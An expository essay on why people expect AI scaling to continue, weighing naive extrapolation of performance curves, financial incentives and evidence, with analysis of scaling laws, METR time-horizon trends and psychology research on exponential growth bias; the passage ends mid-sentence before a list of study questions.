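# Why people believe AI scaling will continue: lay extrapolation of performance curves and the role of financial incentives

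## What is being explained: AI performance curves and belief in continued scaling

Continued scaling is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will keep improving at about its past rate as developers add computing power and data. Stronger versions hold that the same approach will lead to human-level AI. Many engineers and company founders believe that scaling will continue, as do many non-specialists, meaning people without training in machine learning or forecasting, such as most journalists, investors and politicians. Large investments depend on the claim. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) puts the AI spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year and treats that spending as an implicit forecast. Language models drafted this RAND report, and human researchers revised it.

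Non-specialists mostly see the evidence for AI scaling in performance curves, which plot some measure of AI ability against time, computing power or money spent. So far, the curves have gone up. Some critics think readers extend these curves without understanding them. Others think belief in continued scaling spreads because companies and investors profit from it. People may also believe in scaling because the evidence for it has been good. Each explanation could be right about some believers, and which one fits depends partly on what exactly they believe.

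### Curves against computing power and curves against time

Suppose a researcher trains a dozen models that differ only in how much computing power was used to train them, and plots each model's score against that amount. The curve shows how much a model improves because of additional computing power. A chart that plots the scores of the best models on the market against their release dates may look much the same, but it shows only how scores have changed over time, without isolating the effect of computing power.

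Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a curve of AI ability over time. Its index rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 153 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro that November, and to about 159 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. METR, an evaluation group, publishes a similar curve for the length of task that AI can complete.

A curve of AI performance against release date combines the effects of everything developers did between releases, including buying more chips, finding better algorithms and adding new stages of training. The curve keeps its slope only if those inputs, taken together, keep growing as they did before.

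Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how slower growth in computing power could affect METR's trend. In their model, the length of task an AI system can handle depends on computing power multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, and progress in algorithms depends in turn on the computing power available for experiments. Because task length and computing power both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve that of task length. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they put the arrival of month-long tasks (at 50% reliability) in 2033, rather than the 2029 given by extending the trend. Those dates deserve little weight now, because the model leaves out AI speeding up AI research and predates the acceleration of 2026. Still, anyone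 who extends such a trend to 2030 is also forecasting what companies will spend, perhaps without realising it.

### The scaling law for training loss

Researchers describe curves against computing power with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The usual measure of error is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss for a test text is the average over all its tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss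 of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so a lower loss means better prediction.

In its simplest form the law is

L ∝ C^(−a)

where L is the loss, C is the computing power spent on training, and a is a small positive number. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and estimated a at about 0.05, provided the developer divides the computing power well between a larger model and more training. Ten times the computing power then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), which is about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next factor of ten takes another 11% off what remains. Halving the loss takes a factor of 2^20, or roughly a million.

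These are steeply diminishing returns, but the usual chart makes them hard to see. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples, so when both axes are logarithmic, the law appears as a straight line that falls steadily to the right, even though each step along the horizontal axis requires ten times the resources of the one before.

The simple form also has to fail somewhere, since no model can predict every next word that a person will write. A more careful version adds a floor:

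L = L∞ + A·C^(−a)

Here L∞ is the loss that no amount of computing power removes, and A is a constant. The 11% now applies only to the reducible loss, the part above the floor. In a hypothetical case where the loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.5, ten times the computing power cuts the reducible part from 0.5 to about 0.45, and the total falls by less than 3%. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their data without a floor, so their 11% refers to the whole loss, though they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, describes the law as a local empirical model, with different slopes in different experimental regimes. The formula summarises past training runs well, but it does not guarantee that the trend will hold for the next tenfold increase in computing power.

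### What "scaling will continue" can mean

People use the phrase "AI scaling will continue" for at least three claims. The *loss claim* is that loss keeps falling as computing power rises. The *ability claim* is that measured abilities stay on their trend over time. The *human-level claim* is that scaling alone leads to human-level AI. Evidence for one of these claims is at most weak evidence for the next.

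Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28 it jumped suddenly, went up and then down, got worse, or followed no clear trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which loss did track ability, as long as every model learned from the same data. The two results do not fully agree, because Lourie and colleagues found irregular tests even with the same data throughout. Perhaps ability follows loss on average while results on individual tasks vary widely, which would make loss a weak basis for forecasting performance on one particular task.

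Ability can also rise while loss stays the same. After pretraining, developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for ability. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the effect across 19 models that anyone can download. Among models with equal loss, ability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best downloadable models improved. Ivanov says it is uncertain whether the ratio is similar for the leading companies' private models.

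In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models after pretraining, going back to 2022 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

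Because the chart plots loss by date, it isn't enough to tell whether the scaling law failed in the flat years or held in the steep months. OpenAI may have put little extra computing power into pretraining for three years and much more afterwards, or it may have found better methods. Raschka wished for the same plot against training computation, which would help distinguish these explanations. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the bend is partly an artefact, since OpenAI measured loss on computer code and newer models train more on code. Ivanov's results are some evidence against this, because the choice of test text made little difference in the downloadable models.

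A person who said in 2023 that scaling would continue was right over the next three years if they meant that AI would become more capable. If they meant that larger pretraining runs would produce the gains, OpenAI's record gives much less support until 2026.

The ability claim also depends on which test is used. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures around when reasoning models appeared, but a fourth, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, kept to a single straight trend. Several things changed in the same few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer, so it is hard to attribute the acceleration to any one of them. An older summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate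 of AI-written programs from about 65% to about 75%, with a projection of only about 80% for a billion-dollar model. Users had already beaten those figures by finding better ways to apply existing models.

The human-level claim needs still more support. Sarma and colleagues distinguish whether the present trajectory will continue from whether it leads to the right destination, and people can agree on the first question while disagreeing on the second. For example, *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) accepts that scaling is effective but argues that each further increase brings smaller gains and that the way forward lies in systems of AI agents. Rising scores on existing tests do not settle the second question. Sarma and colleagues would look instead at whether models from training runs of $10 billion or more do well on tasks that are genuinely new to them.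 The word "alone" is also ambiguous. Reinforcement learning uses computing power too, so one reader can count o3's gains as scaling while another counts them as a new method.

### Three explanations of the belief

According to the extrapolation explanation, people see a rising line and extend it without knowing what the axes measure or what has kept the line rising. Extending a trend is often a sensible way to forecast, but the criticism is that these people would not notice when the conditions that make it sensible no longer hold, and might well mistake a chart of loss for a chart of intelligence.

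In the financial explanation, money affects belief in scaling in two ways. Insiders, meaning people who work for, lead or own a stake in a company that builds AI models, may be prone to motivated reasoning, which is judging evidence so as to reach a conclusion they want to be true. Other people are then influenced because they hear the case for scaling mostly from insiders. Money and belief can also be correlated through a selection effect, when the people who join the companies or buy the shares are those who already believed in scaling. A survey would find the same correlation in that case, even though money hadn't changed anyone's mind.

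The evidence explanation is that people believe AI scaling will continue because predictions based on scaling have come true. Noticing this does not require technical knowledge, since someone who cannot define loss can still see that AI now does things that people recently said with confidence it could not do.

| Explanation | Who believes | When they came to believe | What changes their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
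| Extrapolation | Mainly non-specialists who have seen the charts; fewer of those who know how researchers made them | After seeing a striking chart, whatever it measures | A visible bend in the line, or the same data on different axes |
| Money | Insiders, investors and their audiences; among equally informed people, those with larger stakes | On acquiring a stake, or on hearing from someone who has one | Selling the stake, or a change in what pays; new results matter little |
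| Evidence | People who follow the results closely, including those with nothing to gain | In steps, after results match or beat earlier forecasts | Failed predictions, such as a much larger model that is no better |

All three explanations predict that more people will believe in continued scaling after a good year for AI, so seeing that rise doesn't help distinguish them. It would be more useful to compare equally informed people with different financial stakes, or to run experiments that change only how a chart looks. The explanations can also be true of the same person. An engineer might read the evidence correctly, join an AI company because of it, and after a few years of holding shares become slower to notice contrary results.

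### Why the origin of a belief does not settle its truth

AI scaling could continue even if everyone who expects it to had either misunderstood the performance charts or owned shares in AI companies. Rejecting a claim because of how people came to believe it is the genetic fallacy. For example, a roofer who wants the repair work may still be right that a roof leaks.

The origins of a person's belief affect how far others should rely on their word. If a chief executive would predict rapid progress whatever the laboratory had found, the prediction is not evidence of what it found. A listener should then judge by other evidence, without treating the prediction as a reason to expect slow progress. Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor warn against deferring to insiders about scaling, and their warning is sound to this extent. Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to investment.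 The boldest forecasts often come from the firms that spend the most, so the spending and the forecasts do not independently confirm each other.

Insiders' motives may also conflict. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures to support shared limits on AI development, while acknowledging that they would give competitors a clearer view of the company.

Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who co-authored the 2020 paper on scaling laws, now help run Anthropic, a company whose value depends heavily on AI continuing to improve. Yet Lourie and colleagues, who criticize the use of such laws to predict performance on tasks, describe the laws for pretraining loss as well established. Rejecting the 2020 result because of its authors' later careers would therefore have been a mistake.

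Belief in a forecast can help make it come true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which began as an observation and became a target that the whole industry planned around. Enthusiasm for scaling, whatever its source, raises money to buy chips, which helps sustain the trend in curves that plot performance over time. It has less effect on the claim about loss, because investors can pay for ten times the computing power, but their enthusiasm doesn't determine how much the loss falls as a result.

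The same test applies to sceptics. A researcher who has spent years on a rival approach stands to gain if scaling fails, and a commentator who has publicly predicted a plateau will look foolish if none arrives. Someone who expects AI to stall because the expert systems boom did in the 1980s is also extrapolating from the past, with fewer data points than the chart readers have. The sceptics may still be right. One of their arguments is that developers will run short of good human-written text, and Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the public stock between 2026 and 2032. Checking this argument means counting the text and finding out whether machine-written data can replace it.

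## What a past curve can support: statistical analyses

METR's chart of AI time horizons is probably the best-known performance curve, and much of the statistical argument about extending such curves concerns it. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes with 50% probability. METR estimates it in several steps, and extrapolations of the curve depend heavily on some of the assumptions in those steps.

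### How METR builds the chart

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed. The first version of the chart, in March 2025, used about 170 of them. Version 1.1, from January 2026, used 228, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each one (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable human time, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for them.

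Each AI system then attempts each task several times. For each system separately, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. For a hypothetical system with a 4-hour horizon and β = 1 (using natural logarithms), the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task.

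The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon against release date:

log h = k + g·d

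where d is the release date and k and g are constants. A straight line in logarithms means growth by a constant factor, so this is an exponential curve, and its doubling time is (log 2)/g. In the first version the doubling time was about seven months. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons themselves. METR's method therefore did not force the points onto a line, and they could have bent.

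METR last updated the analysis on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The old tasks had become too easy for the best AI systems. In February METR (2026) had reported that even the enlarged task set was nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about one working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand and best treated as approximate. AI systems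 did less well on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### The slope is firmer than the points

Single points on the chart are very uncertain, as Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original analysis, stressed in a January 2026 note for METR. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true value was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

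The choice of curve also affects the estimate. In a 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. When Barry altered the data so that the system passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, an improvement on its real results, its horizon fell to 9 hours. This happens because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Dropping the tasks whose text is public brought the estimate down to 7 hours 11 minutes. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

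The slope of the line is much more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

If every horizon is too high by the same factor, every point on a logarithmic axis is too high by the same distance, so the slope doesn't change. The data also span more than 14 doublings, from a couple of seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so getting one end wrong by a factor of two changes the average growth rate by only about 7%.

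An error that grows with the length of the task would matter more. In version 1.1, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Kwa reports a colleague's worry that if those estimates are systematically off, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The mix of tasks also affects the trend, since the new tasks in version 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

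The chart is good evidence that horizons on this kind of task grew roughly exponentially over six or seven years. It is much weaker evidence of the growth rate over the past several months, because that period covers few doublings and the estimate depends on the longest tasks, which are the least well measured.

### An exponential, or the first half of an S

No quantity grows exponentially forever, so what a forecaster would like to know is whether a bend shows up in the data before it matters. For the logistic sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that analysts usually fit, it mostly does not. The curve is

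y = L·e^x / (1 + e^x)

where L is the ceiling and x is time on a suitable scale. Early on, e^x is tiny and the curve is almost the same as the exponential L·e^x. Dividing the sigmoid by that exponential gives 1/(1 + e^x), which is equal to 1 − y/L. In words, a sigmoid that has reached 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential it started as, and one that has reached half its ceiling is at half the exponential.

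METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. A sigmoid does not fall a factor of two below the exponential it resembles early on until it reaches its inflection point, at half its ceiling, when it has only one doubling left. Many points together can reveal a bend earlier than one point can, but not much earlier if they are this noisy.

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a sigmoid. It has seen no slowdown, and when only the left side of the curve is available, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason is right, but it means only that the height of the ceiling is unknown, not that a ceiling is less likely.

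Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the curve had already begun to bend. They took the 15 systems that METR counted as leading when they were released, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted a sigmoid to their time horizons. The sigmoid's inflection point was 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which seems to favor the sigmoid decisively.

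Much of that gap comes from how they measured error. They squared the misses in raw time, whereas METR's line minimises squared misses in logarithms. Consider two mistakes, one about a very weak system and one about a strong one:

| Mistake | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings (base-2 logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 at 3 seconds, when the true value is 0.5 seconds | 0.002 | 6.7 |
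| GPT-5 at 164 minutes, when the true value is 137 minutes | 729 | 0.07 |

The GPT-5 mistake is about 400,000 times worse than the GPT-2 mistake in raw time, but the GPT-2 mistake is about 100 times worse in logarithms. Fitting by squared error in raw time therefore makes the curve's shape depend mostly on a few recent systems, and 8 of the 15 systems came out within 14 months of each other. This has some merit, since a bend would show up in the recent systems first. But the uncertainty in METR's horizons is multiplicative (a factor of two either way), so logarithms are the better choice.

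Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. Another of their results shows that the error figures are weak evidence about the curve's shape. They fitted a more flexible exponential that includes METR's as a special case, and its error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's. If both fits had minimised the same measure of error, the more flexible curve could not have done worse. Their stated aim was to show that a plateau was plausible, and they did not offer the sigmoid as a firm forecast.

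The next systems did not follow the sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing close to it must level off below about four and a half hours. METR had already measured Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 systems, at slightly above that ceiling, but the interval was too wide to be conclusive. Less than two weeks after the paper's date, METR added Opus 4.6 with an estimated horizon more than twice the ceiling. Excluding public tasks lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is still well above the ceiling.

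Part of Ge and colleagues' second argument has held up better. They proposed that a system's horizon is the product of the underlying language model's ability and the gain from training it to reason step by step, each of which follows its own sigmoid. Because the two multiply, the second can keep the horizon rising after the first has flattened, and the result may look like a single exponential for years. On this account, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming that further advances as large as reasoning will arrive in time to sustain the trend. This part of the argument seems correct, and the line itself is not evidence of whether they will.

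The dates they attached to this argument have held up less well. Their fit put the inflection point for the underlying models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The fitted forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, which does not match the figures Faisal gives for November. They also proved that, in a simplified case where equally strong components level off at regular intervals, growth slows each time one levels off. METR's doubling time has instead shortened, from seven months to around four. So if AI progress is a stack of S-curves, the later ones have been steeper or have come closer together.

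### Equal multiples are not equal steps

On METR's chart, the step from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is as tall as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the two steps are also equal increases in difficulty for an AI system. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks using item-response theory. Examiners use this method to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together, based on which candidates answered which questions correctly. It gave Nguyen and Fithian an estimate of each task's difficulty for AI systems, which they could compare with the time the task takes a human.

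METR's method assumes that this difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the line to bend and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. A system can cross most of that range with a small improvement, but it needs a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

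To check that the bend wasn't an artifact of the fit, they left out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results on them. Both of their versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems of GPT-4's era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise, so the evidence for the bend comes from the pooled results.

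Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. They plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its horizon, rescaled it, and got a chart that almost matched METR's (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart may therefore be more reliable as a record of rising ability than as a measurement in hours.

This makes little difference for the past but could make a large one for extrapolation, because extending the line to tasks that take people a month or a year assumes that difficulty keeps rising with human time as it did below 30 hours. Horizons would grow quickly across another stretch where difficulty barely rises with task length, and slowly across one where it rises steeply, even if ability keeps improving at the same pace as before.

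Time horizons vary with the kind of work. Kwa reports that horizons for tasks that require seeing and using a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real work followed the same trend from a lower start, it would lag by about a year and a half at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and by almost three years at seven months. Naam also finds that the gap has been growing, which would make the lag longer than these estimates.

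### The scaling law on different axes

Toby Ord makes a related point about the 2020 scaling laws in his essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power, yet progress looks steady on the usual chart, where a straight line runs from corner to corner. Ord notes that the line fits this way because the axes have been cropped to it. Any power law would look the same if cropped this way, so readers can learn nothing from how steep the line looks.

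Ord then treats 1/loss as a measure of accuracy. By this measure, the computing power required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so 10 per cent more accuracy requires 1.1^20, or almost seven, times as much computing power. On ordinary axes, the requirement rises almost vertically. Ord describes this as poor but predictable scaling, and suggests that progress in AI has been impressive per year but unimpressive per unit of resources.

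Loss has no natural unit of usefulness, and small reductions in it might be very useful, so the second picture is not necessarily more honest than the first. Ord cites estimates that computing power for training grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the amount needed to a third each year, so effective computing power grew twelvefold a year. With an exponent of 0.05, a twelvefold increase lowers the loss by about 12%. METR's horizons, doubling every seven months, grew more than threefold a year. A similar year of progress can therefore appear as a 12% improvement on one chart and a tripling on another. Ord acknowledges that economic returns could rise much faster than technical measures of quality, and that developers may be acting sensibly in paying such steep costs.

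### How long an unexplained trend lasts

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes a default for trends that nobody understands. The title refers to people who respond to every rising AI chart by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Alexander agrees that they do, but objects that these people don't say when. Forecasters of solar power and birth rates have repeatedly predicted bends that did not appear, and Alexander ranks the prediction by Ge and colleagues first among such mistakes.

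When someone knows nothing about what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Suppose a sign beside a geyser lists its last eruption as 100,000 years ago. A visitor who knows nothing else should not expect an eruption within the hour, because it would be a remarkable coincidence to arrive just as so long a wait ended. If the sign instead lists the last eruption as ten minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely.

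The calculation for AI runs as follows. Say the trend began in 2019 and has lasted seven years. Assume that the present is a random moment in the trend's life, so that the fraction of its life already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within two more years only if its total life is less than nine years, which means that more than 7/9 of it is over. The chance of that is

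1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22%.

The trend has an even chance of being less than half over, and so of lasting at least seven more years. This assumes that the trend's lifetime follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, and Alexander admits to not knowing what that assumption would mean for AI.

The forecast depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 1, the median remaining time is seven years and the mean is infinite. If "on average" refers to the mean, the exponent must be 2, and the chance of the trend ending within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

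The starting date matters just as much. METR's faster doubling goes back only to about 2024. If someone asks at the end of 2026 how much longer that pace will last, it will have lasted about three years, and the first formula gives a 2/5 chance, again 40%, that it ends within two more. Both starting dates are reasonable because they apply to different questions. The 2019 date applies to whether AI will keep improving quickly, and the 2024 date to whether it will keep improving at the particular, much higher speed that many short forecasts rely on.

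The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. A tenant seven years into a ten-year lease should not expect to stay another seven, because they know the lease ends in three. Lindy's law is meant for people who don't know what might end the thing they are observing, but people who follow AI know that the trend has depended on inputs that someone has to buy.

### Computing power, data and money

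Alexander accepts that understanding the process is better than relying on any default forecast, and he challenges people who predict a plateau to produce a model that estimates, for example, how fast data centres will grow or algorithms will improve. The demand is fair, but it applies equally to people who confidently extend the line upwards.

Computing power that grows fourfold a year grows by a factor of 4^7, or about 16,000, in seven years. For the trend to last another seven years on the same terms, developers would need another 16,000-fold increase. If a large training run costs $1 billion now, one at the end of that period would cost $16 trillion at constant computing prices, or $1.6 trillion if computing became ten times cheaper. Assuming that a trend will last as long again is therefore quite demanding, rather than neutral, when the trend depends on exponentially growing inputs.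 Investors' enthusiasm can sustain the purchases for a while, but hardly through the whole 16,000-fold increase.

Better algorithms have contributed almost as much to AI progress as computing power, on the estimates that Ord cites, and they could make up for slower growth in chips. AI may now be helping to improve them. A METR study from November 2026, which Newsroom America mentions, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The contribution of data is harder to judge. Alexander observes that researchers keep finding new ways to generate data when the old sources run short, and that nobody knows how long this can continue. A forecaster who leaves out algorithms or data could easily be wrong by years, in either direction.

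*METR Time Horizons*, a post published after the release of version 1.1, makes a causal forecast. It puts growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. While reinforcement learning is a small part of the budget, a developer can increase it tenfold by shifting money from other uses. Once it is a large part, another tenfold increase requires a total budget several times as large. Faisal's figure for November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months, equals tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by then, though the forecast period had another year to run.

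## Experiments on how untrained people extend a curve

Psychologists have tested how people extend curves since the 1970s, mostly with examples about savings, pollution and epidemics. They have usually found that most people underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become, a tendency called exponential growth bias. Critics who blame belief in AI scaling on naive extrapolation assume the opposite, that people who see a rising curve extend it too far.

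Suppose an AI system has a time horizon of one hour and horizons double every seven months. Three years contain about 5.14 doublings, so the horizon would reach 2^5.14, or about 35 hours. Someone who extends the trend as a straight line would see that the horizon rose by half an hour in the last seven months, from 30 minutes to an hour, and would add another half-hour for each seven months to come. That gives 1 + 5.14 × 0.5, or about 3.6 hours, which is about a tenth of the exponential forecast from the same data.

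### The 1975 experiment and its wrong answer

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known experiment in 1975. They showed people the early values of an exponentially growing pollution index and asked them to estimate a later one. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

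Wagenaar and Sagaria used 25,000 as the correct answer, but the true value was e^10, or about 22,026. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called the study seriously flawed and criticized researchers for repeating its errors for decades. This error changes little. It made the target 13.5% too high, so the cut-off for "less than a tenth" should have been about 2,200 instead of 2,500. Correcting it may change how a few participants are classified, but the error can't explain why most of them missed by a factor of ten. Stronger support for the result comes from other researchers, who have found the same bias with different materials.

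Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe a simple model that fitted the 1975 answers. If the true series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as though the factor were

α·e^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. In other words, people did expect growth to compound, but at far too low a rate. Take a series that grows by a factor of e at each step, so that b = 1 and the first five values are roughly 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, a person would expect growth of 22% a step instead of 172%, and would put the tenth value at about 400. The same person would expect the one-hour AI horizon to reach only about two hours in three years, which is even less than the straight-line forecast. As the title of the 1978 paper suggests, showing people more of the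 series did not help.

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer distinguish arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual errors that it can't fix, such as misunderstanding what exponential growth is.

People are less likely to underestimate exponential growth when it is described by its doubling time instead of its daily growth rate. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people how many cases of a disease a country would have after 30 days. The right answer was about 13,000. People who were told that cases grew by 9% a day gave a median answer of 5,000, and 65% of them guessed too low. With the same growth described by its doubling time, the median was 15,000 and 41% guessed too low. For a faster-growing disease, the share who guessed too low fell from 90% to 67%. People usually hear METR's trend described by its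 doubling time, which is the more helpful form, but most people given that form in the study still guessed too low when growth was fast.

Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made considerably less error when a series fell than when it rose. The same progress in AI can be plotted as a rising time horizon or a falling price per task, and this finding suggests that people would misjudge the falling price less.

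### Tables, graphs and the choice of axis

*How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments, with 1,565 people, that tested whether graphs help people forecast. In the first, on 28 March 2020, Americans saw five weeks of data on confirmed cases as a line graph, as a table or in the text of a mock news article, and forecast the totals three, six and nine days later. People who saw tables forecast more accurately than those who saw graphs, but those who saw graphs were more confident. Other studies cited in the paper found graphs better than tables for data with a trend, so the advantage of tables may not be general.

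The choice of axis also affects how people extend a curve. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of hypothetical epidemics, which grew by an average of 31% to 38% a day, and asked for the number of cases on day 30. They plotted each epidemic on a linear and on a logarithmic axis, which ran up to either 1,000 or 10,000 cases. People underestimated most when the axis was linear and ran to 10,000, which made the early growth look nearly flat. On logarithmic axes, their estimates were close to correct for the slowest epidemic, and the range of the axis made no difference. The logarithmic axis helped less as growth got faster. At 36% a day and above, it was clearly better only than the linear axis that ran to 10,000.

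Logarithmic axes probably help because people are good at extending straight lines. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated noisy exponential ones. Logarithmic axes, cleaner data and better knowledge of mathematics all reduced the error.

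But a logarithmic axis makes it harder to say what the line means, as Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found with students at two universities in Vilnius. About half studied foreign languages and half computer science. All of them saw the same invented COVID-19 figures for three countries, on either a linear or a logarithmic axis, and answered the same five questions:

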